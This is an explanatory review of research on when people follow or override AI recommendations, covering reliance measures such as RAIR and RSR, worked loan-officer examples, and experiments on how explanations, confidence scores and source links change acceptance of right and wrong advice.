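# Explaining why to follow or override an AI recommendation, and the effects on human judgement

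## Following and overriding AI advice, and how reliance is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose diagnoses, credit decisions and verdicts on news claims. Such a proposal is a recommendation if the person receiving it is free to decide otherwise, and a person who does so deviates from the recommendation, or overrides it. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human-computer interaction study what makes people follow or override recommendations. Much of their work concerns explanations, which are information about why the system made its recommendation or why the person's decision differs from it. Many of these researchers proposed explanations to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have used measures of trust, agreement and accuracy as if they were interchangeable.

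### A loan officer's decision

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that has paired a machine-learning model with human loan officers since mid-2023. The model analyses the applicant's submission and more than 20,000 other variables, then produces a report recommending whether to approve the loan and at what amount, interest rate and term. A loan officer then talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer makes the final decision and must file the reasons for it.

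Suppose the model recommends refusing a loan to a shop owner whose accounts show two months with hardly any income. In the interview she explains that a burst pipe closed the shop, and that her brother will help with repayments if she needs it. The officer approves the loan. The burst pipe and the brother's offer are private information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the AI system does not. Chen and colleagues found similar information in real loan officers' notes, including comments on family support and on the causes of odd cash flows.

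Three kinds of explanation could play a part in this decision. First, the system can give its own reasons, for instance that the gap in income raised the estimated risk of default. Second, a comparison can show where the system's reasoning differs from the officer's. Here, the model treated the gap as a sign of a weak business, while the officer attributed it to one accident. A contrastive explanation accounts for why the AI chose refusal rather than the approval that the officer chose or was likely to choose. Third, the officer can give reasons for deviating from the recommendation, as the lender requires.

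Two parties can agree on a decision for different reasons. For example, an officer and a model may both refuse an applicant on unrelated grounds. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, therefore treats agreement on decisions and agreement in reasoning separately. It also cites earlier evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they already agree with its conclusion, so they can miss a difference in reasoning when they don't override the AI.

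### Forms of system explanation

The system's reasons can take several forms. Feature weights measure how much each input moved the recommendation, and in which direction. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used them in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that had most influenced the classifier. Example-based explanations show similar cases, such as earlier shops with the same gap in income and how their loans turned out. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the result, for example that the model would have recommended approval if the shop had had one more month of normal income.

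Some explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), researchers had ChatGPT explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine or deceptive. Their prompt already contained the verdict, so ChatGPT was justifying a given conclusion, and its text did not necessarily describe how any model had reached it.

An explanation can be local, giving the reasons for a single recommendation, or global, describing the system's overall logic, for example by ranking the factors that weigh most across all applications. Either kind can mislead. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a right recommendation can come with a wrong explanation, and a wrong recommendation with a plausible one. Borrowers may need explanations too. In a research note, *Credit where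 credit is due* (2025), Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, tested whether different "genres" of explanation help consumers judge if an algorithm-assisted credit decision is mistaken.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the system, usually measured by questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Reliance is acting on a recommendation, which researchers can observe directly. Either can occur without the other. A client may distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject one particular suggestion. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived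 risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that the correlation across people between trusting a system and depending on it was, on average, quite low. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* reports that when stated trust fell, reliance did not consistently change to match.

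*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, found a moderate positive correlation between trust and agreement with the AI's advice across all participants (r = 0.425). Within each of the three explanation conditions, however, the correlation was negative: -0.35 among people who saw no explanation, -0.35 among those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a non-significant -0.17 among those who saw an explanation of its verdict. This pattern arises when the groups differ in both average trust and average agreement. The pooled correlation then reflects differences between conditions and is not evidence that more trusting people follow more advice under the same conditions.

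Trust scores can also fail to reflect a change in behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.40 with explanations and 4.45 without. Yet when participants had first misjudged a review and the AI's advice was right, those who saw explanations switched to the right answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for those who did not. People who reported more trust made this switch more often, but they also gave up more of their own right answers when the advice was wrong.

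Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right moments. They kept 22 studies from 729 search results and excluded several others because those had recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. They object that the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's, includes every case in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction measures how often people who initially disagreed with the AI moved to its answer, whether or not that answer was right. Accuracy measures how many final decisions were right but not how people reached them. A person may also report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them.

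If explanations raised trust in a study, a hospital or bank still cannot conclude that its staff will follow more recommendations. Even when people do follow more recommendations, they may not be following the right ones. Researchers therefore distinguish over-reliance, which is following a wrong recommendation, from under-reliance, which is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. It requires people to tell the two apart, not to have any particular level of confidence in the machine.

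### Two ratios and a first judgement

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to measure that discrimination. A participant judges a case alone, sees the recommendation, and judges again. The first judgement, the advice and the final judgement can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the first judgement and the advice coincide. Schemmer and colleagues set these aside, because someone who holds the same answer from start to finish has not revealed whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. The other four all start from a disagreement, and they yield two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

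RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was at first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was at first right and the AI wrong

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. A person who always follows the AI's advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while a person who always keeps their own answer has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Scoring 1 on both would require perfectly distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues treat that as a theoretical goal, because some AI errors are random and have no pattern to detect.

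Both denominators depend on what the person thought before seeing the advice, so researchers must record a judgement at that point. Suppose a loan officer refuses a sound borrower, as the model recommended. The advice caused the error if the officer had meant to approve the loan, but only confirmed it if the officer had already meant to refuse. The file shows the same decision either way. Schemmer and colleagues add that the difference matters ethically as well as statistically, because in the first case the system led a competent person into a mistake.

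People who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice may anchor on their own answer. Earlier research suggests that this reduces over-reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues suspect that it also lowered RAIR in their experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image-classification experiment run both with and without a first judgement, and found that people followed the AI less often and were less accurate when they judged alone first. In many workplaces, people see the advice first. Officers at the Chinese lender receive the model's report before they meet the applicant, so their files show when they deviated from the advice but not when they changed their minds, and researchers cannot compute RAIR or RSR from them. Still, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a judgement before the advice. The same number recruited lay people or crowd workers, so their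 results may not apply to loan officers or doctors.

Both ratios also assume that there is a right answer. A lender learns whether an approved borrower repays, but not whether a refused borrower would have. Personal and moral questions may have no single right answer. Even when there is one, people may care about something else. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers overrode profit-maximising recommendations more often when explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. Some of those overrides count as under-reliance if the standard is repayment, but a person who objects to the discrimination would count them as correct.

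### A worked example

Take 100 loan applications, each with a right answer of either approve or refuse. Before any advice appears, the officer and the AI would both be right in 60 of them. In 20 only the AI is right, in 10 only the officer is right, and in 10 neither is. The officer alone would therefore score 70 and the AI alone 80. If officers keep the answers on which both agree, the number of right final decisions is

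60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR

Say that RAIR is 50% and RSR 70% when officers see bare recommendations, and that an explanation moves them to 75% and 40%.

| Before the advice | Cases | Right at the end, no explanation | Right at the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
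| Total | 100 | 77 | 79 |

Accuracy rises by two points, but officers now give up their own correct answer in six of the ten cases where only they were right, up from three. Reporting accuracy alone would hide this and make the explanation look like a success. Accuracy also remains below the 80% that the lender would get by always following the AI, and far below the 90% it would get if officers always knew when to follow the AI and when to override it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a real study, where explanations with examples were associated with a higher RAIR than feature weights were, and with a lower RSR than no explanation.

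Schemmer and colleagues give the condition under which a person adds anything to the AI. The right answers that the person rescues from bad advice must outnumber the right recommendations that the person turns down:

RSR × (cases in which only the person is right) > (1 - RAIR) × (cases in which only the AI is right)

Without the explanation, the officer corrects 7 of the AI's mistakes but rejects 10 of its correct recommendations, which leaves 3 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone. With the explanation, the officer corrects 4 mistakes and rejects 5 correct recommendations, which leaves 1 fewer. An explanation that raised RAIR to 75% and left RSR at 70% would bring the total to 82 correct decisions, 2 more than the AI alone.

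The two-point gain also depends on the mix of cases. If the mix were reversed, so that only the AI was right in 10 cases and only the officer in 20, the same explanation and the same change in behaviour would lower the total from 79 to 75.5, because the AI would be right less often than the officers.

The over-reliance rate in the table depends on how over-reliance is defined. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies take what they call the traditional view, which counts every final decision that matches wrong advice. The AI is wrong in 20 of the table's cases. Without the explanation, the officer ends up with the AI's answer in 13 of them, 10 in which the officer was also wrong at first and 3 in which the officer gave up a right answer, so the rate is 65%. Another ten studies follow Schemmer and colleagues, who consider only the cases in which the person was right at first.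 There are 10 of these in the table, and the officer gave up the right answer in 3, so the rate is 30%. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates across papers needs to check which denominator the researchers used.

### How much people follow, and which cases

If every final decision that matches the AI's counts as following it, the officer in the example follows 83 recommendations without the explanation and 91 with it. Perfect discrimination would mean following 90. An officer who follows 91 recommendations gets 79 decisions right, while one who follows 90 could get 90 right. The two officers override almost the same number of recommendations, but in different cases.

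Schoeffer and colleagues work out the general relationship between how often people follow AI recommendations and how accurate their decisions are, for decisions with two options. In their basic example, an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows 7 of its 10 recommendations. If the person follows the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. Each time the person follows a wrong recommendation in place of a right one, two decisions are wrong, the one followed and the one overridden. Accuracy can therefore be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% when the person follows 70% of the recommendations.

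If an AI is right 70% of the time, a person who follows 70% of its recommendations but can't tell right ones from wrong ones would on average be right 58% of the time. They would follow 70% of the right recommendations (49 points) and override 30% of the wrong ones (9 points). As long as the AI is right more than half the time, such a person's accuracy rises steadily as they follow it more often, and reaches the AI's own 70% only when they follow every recommendation. An explanation that only makes people more compliant will therefore raise their accuracy without making them better at judging the advice.

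Schoeffer and colleagues compare two explanations using a hypothetical group that follows half of an AI's recommendations at random and gets 50% of its decisions right. One explanation lowers the share of recommendations followed to 30% and the other raises it to 90%, but both raise accuracy to 60%, so an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would rate them equal. Yet 60% is the best accuracy possible when the group follows 30% of recommendations, because every recommendation it follows is right, and the worst possible when it follows 90%, because every recommendation it overrides is right.

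In small samples, luck can also be mistaken for skill. If an AI is right in seven of ten cases, and a person follows seven of its recommendations at random and overrides the other three, the person will get more cases right than the AI about 18% of the time. But when an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations cannot beat it, however well they choose which ones to follow.

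Recent experiments increasingly separate right advice from wrong advice, as this argument requires. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at telling the two apart. By contrast, in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. These evaluators disagreed with the algorithm about as often as those who could not see the factors, but their overrides more often corrected a mistake.

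## What an explanation of the recommendation does to acceptance and trust

In many experiments, people follow an AI recommendation more often when they see reasons for it, often whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Other experiments have found different patterns, including one in which people became more reluctant to take the AI's advice. In some workplaces, too, showing reasons lowered acceptance. The results probably differ partly because only some reasons help people tell a right recommendation from a wrong one.

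### Why a reason makes advice more acceptable

Suppose again that the lender's model recommends refusing the shop owner's loan. If its report contains only the word "refuse", the officer has to work out what might be wrong with the application. If the report adds that her income nearly stopped for two months, and that borrowers with such gaps default more often, the officer can picture how the loan would go bad, so refusal seems more plausible and the officer is more likely to accept it. But the explanation leaves out the burst pipe, so the officer would read the same true statements whether or not she would repay.

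A convincing reason should make the officer more confident only if convincing reasons accompany right recommendations more often than wrong ones. If a model is right in 75% of cases, the odds that a recommendation is right are 3 to 1. If 90% of its right recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones come with a convincing reason, reading such a reason leaves the odds at 3 to 1, and people who let the reasons sway them accept more of both. If only 30% of the wrong ones come with a convincing reason, reading one raises the odds to 3 × (0.9 ÷ 0.3), or 9 to 1. An unconvincing reason lowers them to 3 × (0.1 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.43 to 1, and the officer would do better to override.

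Several habits lead people to overestimate how informative an explanation is. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note that participants in earlier studies often made little effort to examine explanations, and may have judged them by fluency or superficial signs of expertise. People may also assume that a system is trustworthy because it explains itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites work by Eiband and colleagues showing that "placebic" explanations, which add no useful content, can raise trust.

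An explanation can also draw attention away from the case. The same paper cites Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people who could see how a model reached its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning. A loan officer who studies how the model weighed the two bad months may similarly spend less time asking the owner what happened in them.

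### Following right and wrong advice

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of explanations on 308 US adults, who each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so that most people would need help. For each question, participants saw a response from "Theta", a fictional language model that gave the wrong answer half the time. Some of Theta's responses were a single sentence. Others added a paragraph of supporting detail, which the researchers had obtained by asking ChatGPT why the given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

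When the response contained no links to sources, the explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The second increase is smaller, perhaps because participants already agreed with so many of the wrong answers, which seemed more believable than the right ones on these deliberately difficult questions. Participants' average confidence in their final answers also rose, from 4.55 to 5.26 on a seven-point scale when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

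Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well each response justified its answer. With explanations, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Without them, the ratings were 2.58 and 2.81. Explanations therefore made both right and wrong answers seem much better justified, but how justified an answer seemed gave participants almost no clue to whether it was right. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65.3% to 27.6%.

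Part of the difference may reflect suspicion of answers without explanations. In their final comments, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one called such answers "too hard to trust". Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, so a one-sentence response may look odd to people who use them. An experiment that compares a paragraph with a single sentence therefore measures distrust of the short answer as well as the appeal of the longer one.

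The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were much shorter, at one or two sentences. In that experiment, 240 German-speaking adults who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Each listing came with photographs, technical details and a recommendation from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. Three independent car experts had set the correct answers, and the researchers selected listings so that the AI was right on 12 of the 16.

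Participants followed right recommendations 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong recommendations 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. That estimate is imprecise because each participant saw only four wrong recommendations. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of overriding a wrong recommendation runs from a fall of 31% to a rise of 20%. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that explanations led participants to follow right advice more often, but it cannot rule out that they also led participants to override wrong advice substantially less often.

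The researchers also showed some participants two extra verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. When the two verdicts agreed, participants who saw them followed right recommendations more often than those who did not (80.0% against 70.8%) and overrode wrong ones less often (25.0% against 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, which might have served as a warning, seeing them made almost no difference to either rate.

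The researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% both for listings where the verdicts agreed and for those where they did not, so agreement was no evidence that the recommendation was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Participants still acted as if a second source had confirmed the recommendation. This fits the account of plausibility above, since the advice seemed better supported but was no easier to check.

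Participants who saw both the extra verdicts and the explanations followed right advice more often than those who saw only the recommendation (77.4% against 67.8%), but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They lost 0.88 of a percentage point on wrong advice for each point they gained on right advice. Agreeing with the AI more often regardless of the case would lose one point for each point gained. Their overall accuracy was higher, at 66.9% against 61.8%, because three quarters of the recommendations were right, but they would have scored 75% by following the AI every time.

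### Longer explanations and greater confidence

Length alone can also make an explanation more persuasive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. They measured a calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's internal confidence, and a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and the model could tell right answers from wrong ones.

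*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes experiments with 301 participants, who overestimated how often an AI model was right when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident still, even when the answers were no more accurate, and did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Koch interprets this as readers treating length and fluency as signs of expertise.

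Given this result, some of the added confidence in Kim and colleagues' experiment could have come from length regardless of content, because the explained answers were also far longer than the unexplained ones. Kim and colleagues also suggest that chatbots often explain at length because people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations and developers often train language models on people's preferences between responses. Such training may favour a style that raises readers' confidence whether or not the answer is accurate.

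Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues then changed the wording of the explanations to better reflect the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. The model's confidence carried some information about whether it was right, so people could now use the wording to judge which answers to doubt more. The effect of the wording therefore depends on whether it varies with the reliability of the answer.

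But other kinds of help can also make people overconfident. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared several kinds of help for people checking factual claims. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who received help had an average confidence above 0.6 in their wrong judgements, while unaided people had low confidence throughout. People who read a language model's explanation were less confident than those who read retrieved passages of evidence, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

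### Experiments with different results

In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* (2024), Walter found that people were less likely to accept AI advice when it came with both explanations and confidence scores, which indicate how sure the AI is of each recommendation. The experiment randomly assigned 126 people to different versions of an image-classification task. The combination made participants better at keeping their own right answers when the AI was wrong, but also less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right.

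Walter's result shows that added information can make people more cautious, but it concerns explanations and confidence scores together. A low score can put people off a recommendation even if the reasons look sensible. They may also see a moderately high score as a sign of weakness, especially if they had assumed that the AI was nearly always right. Either reaction would protect them from some bad advice but also make them reject some good advice.

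Schemmer and colleagues got a more favourable result in their hotel-review experiment, where highlighting words raised RAIR without significantly changing RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found no such benefit from the same general method of highlighting the features that most influenced the model's output.

In that experiment, 274 people identified the species of birds in 12 photographs, using reference pictures. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12 birds, and participants knew only that it was about as accurate as an average person. One group saw the suggestion alone. A second also saw the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the AI, a third saw the two training photographs that were most similar by the AI's internal measurements, and a fourth saw similar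 photographs with the influential parts highlighted.

The table shows these results alongside those from Kim and colleagues' experiment and the used-car experiment. The percentages for the bird task are not directly comparable with the others because they cover only cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right.

| Experiment | What the percentages count | Explanation | AI right: without → with | AI wrong: without → with |
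|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no source links | Final answers matching the AI's | Paragraph of detail | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Final answers matching the AI's | One or two sentences | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* | Switches to a right answer, or away from one | Highlighted parts | 41.1% → 33.1% | 11.2% → 16.3% |
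| Same experiment | As above | Similar photographs | 41.1% → 49.0% | 11.2% → 20.7% |
| Same experiment | As above | Both | 41.1% → 50.4% | 11.2% → 27.3% |

Participants who saw similar photographs, with or without highlighting, gave up significantly more of their correct answers than those who saw no explanation. They also accepted significantly more correct advice than those who saw highlighting alone. Highlighting alone had no significant effect compared with no explanation. None of the three kinds of explanation improved final accuracy, which was 66.9% in the group without explanations and between 63.4% and 65.5% in the others.

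Similar photographs can easily make a mistake look reasonable. If the AI confuses two species, the training photographs it treats as closest may well show birds of the wrong species that resemble the one being identified. The participant sees a real resemblance and takes it as support for the suggestion. The second part of the experiment, in which participants had to guess which species the AI would name using only the explanation, supports this interpretation. When the AI was wrong and the photographs matched its suggestion, participants guessed its answer 33.6 percentage points more accurately with similar photographs than with highlighting alone. In the main task, however, such photographs were associated with a greater loss of right answers. The researchers doubt whether guessing the AI's answer shows that people understood why it gave that answer.

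### What could account for the differences

The style of an explanation does not by itself determine how people respond to advice. The bird researchers cite an experiment by Humer and colleagues in which similar examples helped people identify wrong advice, the opposite of their own result. They also cite two other studies. Wang and Yin found that feature explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, while examples did not. Du and colleagues found no significant difference between the two styles in how often people accepted advice in a clinical setting.

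The task could matter more. Schemmer and colleagues' participants chose between two verdicts on a text and could judge for themselves whether the highlighted words sounded fake. The bird task offered several species, so someone who doubts the AI's suggestion still has to work out which of the others is right, and may be tempted to accept the suggestion anyway. The bird researchers suggest that the kind of material and the number of possible answers may affect how explanations work, but no experiment here varied these while keeping the explanation the same.

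People's own ability also seems to matter. In the bird experiment, explanation styles differed in their effects only among participants whose first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's, and who therefore had the most right answers to lose. The less able participants improved more overall, but the researchers attribute this to the AI's recommendations being better than their first answers, not to the explanations. The subgroup results were statistically weak, with confidence intervals reported at the 90% level, so later experiments would need to confirm the pattern.

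Another difference is how convincing the explanations for wrong answers were. Kim and colleagues obtained a fluent defence of every wrong answer, and participants rated these defences as highly as those of right answers. A system whose explanations were visibly weaker when it was wrong would help readers spot its errors. Contradictions within an explanation and links to sources can both help, but only if readers notice the contradictions or use the links.

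The experimental procedure could also explain some of the disagreement. Participants in the bird and hotel-review experiments recorded an answer before they saw any advice, while the used-car buyers and Theta's readers did not. People who have already answered can compare the AI's reasons with their own answer, but people who see the recommendation first may use those reasons to form an opinion. Explanations might therefore be more persuasive when the recommendation comes first, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to test this.

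### What happens to stated trust

Trust questionnaires often show little change when a recommendation is explained, as in the hotel-review experiment. They should show a change if explanations raise acceptance by making people trust the system. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined the connection between trust and behaviour in more detail.

Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw which features of the car had contributed to the AI's recommendation. The researchers' model was originally 98% accurate, but they altered some of the data it received so that half of its recommendations were wrong. Participants never learned how well they or the AI were doing.

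The researchers counted "positive consultations", in which a person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and "negative consultations", in which a person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Participants averaged 0.60 positive switches and 0.995 negative ones, so consulting the AI made more decisions worse than better. These averages include people who saw no explanations.

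Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105), helpful switches (0.039) and trust in the AI's competence (0.097). In a sample of 200, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Explanations were randomly assigned, and the results give no clear evidence that they raised trust or changed behaviour in this task.

In Matschak and colleagues' study, participants who saw explanations rated the system as more transparent. Those who rated it as more transparent also trusted its competence more and assigned it more responsibility for the outcome. Both attitudes predicted more harmful switches (coefficients of 0.265 for trust and 0.327 for responsibility), but neither significantly predicted helpful ones. The researchers' main argument, based on these perceptions, is that explanations can make a system appear competent and responsible,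 so people check its individual recommendations less carefully.

This chain is plausible, but the experiment randomised only its first link. Perceived transparency correlated at 0.774 with trust, but at only 0.230 with actually seeing an explanation. Some participants may have rated the AI as clear, competent and responsible simply because they had a good opinion of it. The researchers also report that transparency directly protected against harmful switches, with a coefficient of -0.255. But before they adjusted for trust and responsibility, people who saw the system as more transparent made slightly more harmful switches. An estimate that changes sign when closely related attitudes are added to the statistical model needs confirmation from an experiment that changes those attitudes separately.

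Together with the hotel-review results, the study suggests that people who trust the AI more also tend to follow its advice more, whether the advice is good or bad. In the car-price experiment, trust had a positive simple correlation with both helpful switches (0.174) and harmful ones (0.263).

Explanations have had much larger effects on people's opinions of individual answers than on their trust in the system. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding a paragraph of detail to an answer roughly doubled people's ratings of how well it was justified. A trust questionnaire at the end of a session measures people's opinion of the system's competence over many recommendations. Someone can find one explanation persuasive and accept that answer without thinking more highly of the system, which would explain how acceptance can rise while average trust stays the same.

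### Pooled estimates

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues combined the results of many experiments in a 2022 meta-analysis, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes. They found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions brought no further improvement. In a larger 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI performed worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. That result is for AI assistance as a whole, so it doesn't estimate what explanations add.

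An average effect near zero on performance does not mean that explanations leave behaviour unchanged. For decisions with two options, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × rise in following right advice) - (share that is wrong × rise in following wrong advice)

In the used-car experiment, explanations made people follow right advice 4.7 percentage points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often. Since 75% of the advice was right, accuracy rose by 0.75 × 4.7 - 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where half of the answers were wrong, adding a paragraph of explanation to a bare answer raised agreement by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, so accuracy rose by 3.2 points. But when the response already included links to sources, adding the paragraph raised agreement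 by 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 for wrong ones, and accuracy fell by about 1.1 points. A meta-analysis of accuracy alone could average such results to almost zero, which would hide the increase in agreement found in all three comparisons.

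## When an explanation helps a person catch a wrong recommendation

An explanation can protect someone from a wrong recommendation only if they check the explanation and the check can reveal the mistake. Many explanations don't meet both conditions, and checking often takes more effort than people are willing to make.

### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People can accept a recommendation, which takes almost no effort but risks a mistake, or they can work on the task by solving it alone or checking the recommendation. They weigh the effort of that work against what they would gain from a right answer.

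On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the task alone. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as the task, people have no new reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this was the problem in some earlier experiments. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The AI's explanation broke the meal down into ingredients, but people then had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up.

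They tested the account in five studies, in which 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested one. The AI was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

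The first study varied task difficulty by using small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and large (50 by 50) mazes. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy on large ones. This fits the account, since people can solve a small maze almost at a glance, while tracing a line through a large one is far quicker than searching for the exit. The researchers had also expected the path to reduce over-reliance on medium mazes. The estimate was in that direction but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

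Next they varied the difficulty of the explanation. Some participants got the same path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to match to the maze step by step. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. Another version coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, although each saw only three. A real system could rarely offer such help, because it would first have to detect its own mistake.

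The researchers also varied the reward. On the largest mazes, 114 people earned one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. The rate might matter because it changes how much a person gains by checking. If an AI is right 80% of the time, checking perfectly instead of accepting every suggestion would earn an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate, but only a fifth of a cent more at the lower rate.

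In the last study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers measured how much pay each person would give up for the explanation by raising the lower offer after each refusal and reducing it after each acceptance. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

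These results support the account for mazes, where the explanation is unusual because a person can prove the suggestion right by following the path to the exit without meeting a wall. The reasons for refusing a loan don't offer that kind of proof. A loan officer can quickly confirm the two bad months, but has to interview the shop owner to find out about the burst pipe. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that feature weights and contrastive examples may give people only a rough idea of how a system works, without showing whether its prediction is correct.

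### Sources, contradictions and evidence

People can check a factual answer against other sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional language model Theta, some responses came with three links. When the response had no explanation, links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Explanations, by contrast, had raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When the response included an explanation, links lowered agreement with wrong answers by less, from 82.8% to 76.9%.

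Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time Theta offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them and 19.5% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect who was more careful or doubtful to begin with. Most answers from people who clicked were still wrong, although the linked pages were relevant and tended to be accurate. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links also raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

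A smaller study by the same researchers shows how a source can expose an error. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources. In 11 cases, participants reached the right answer even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those they had checked sources.

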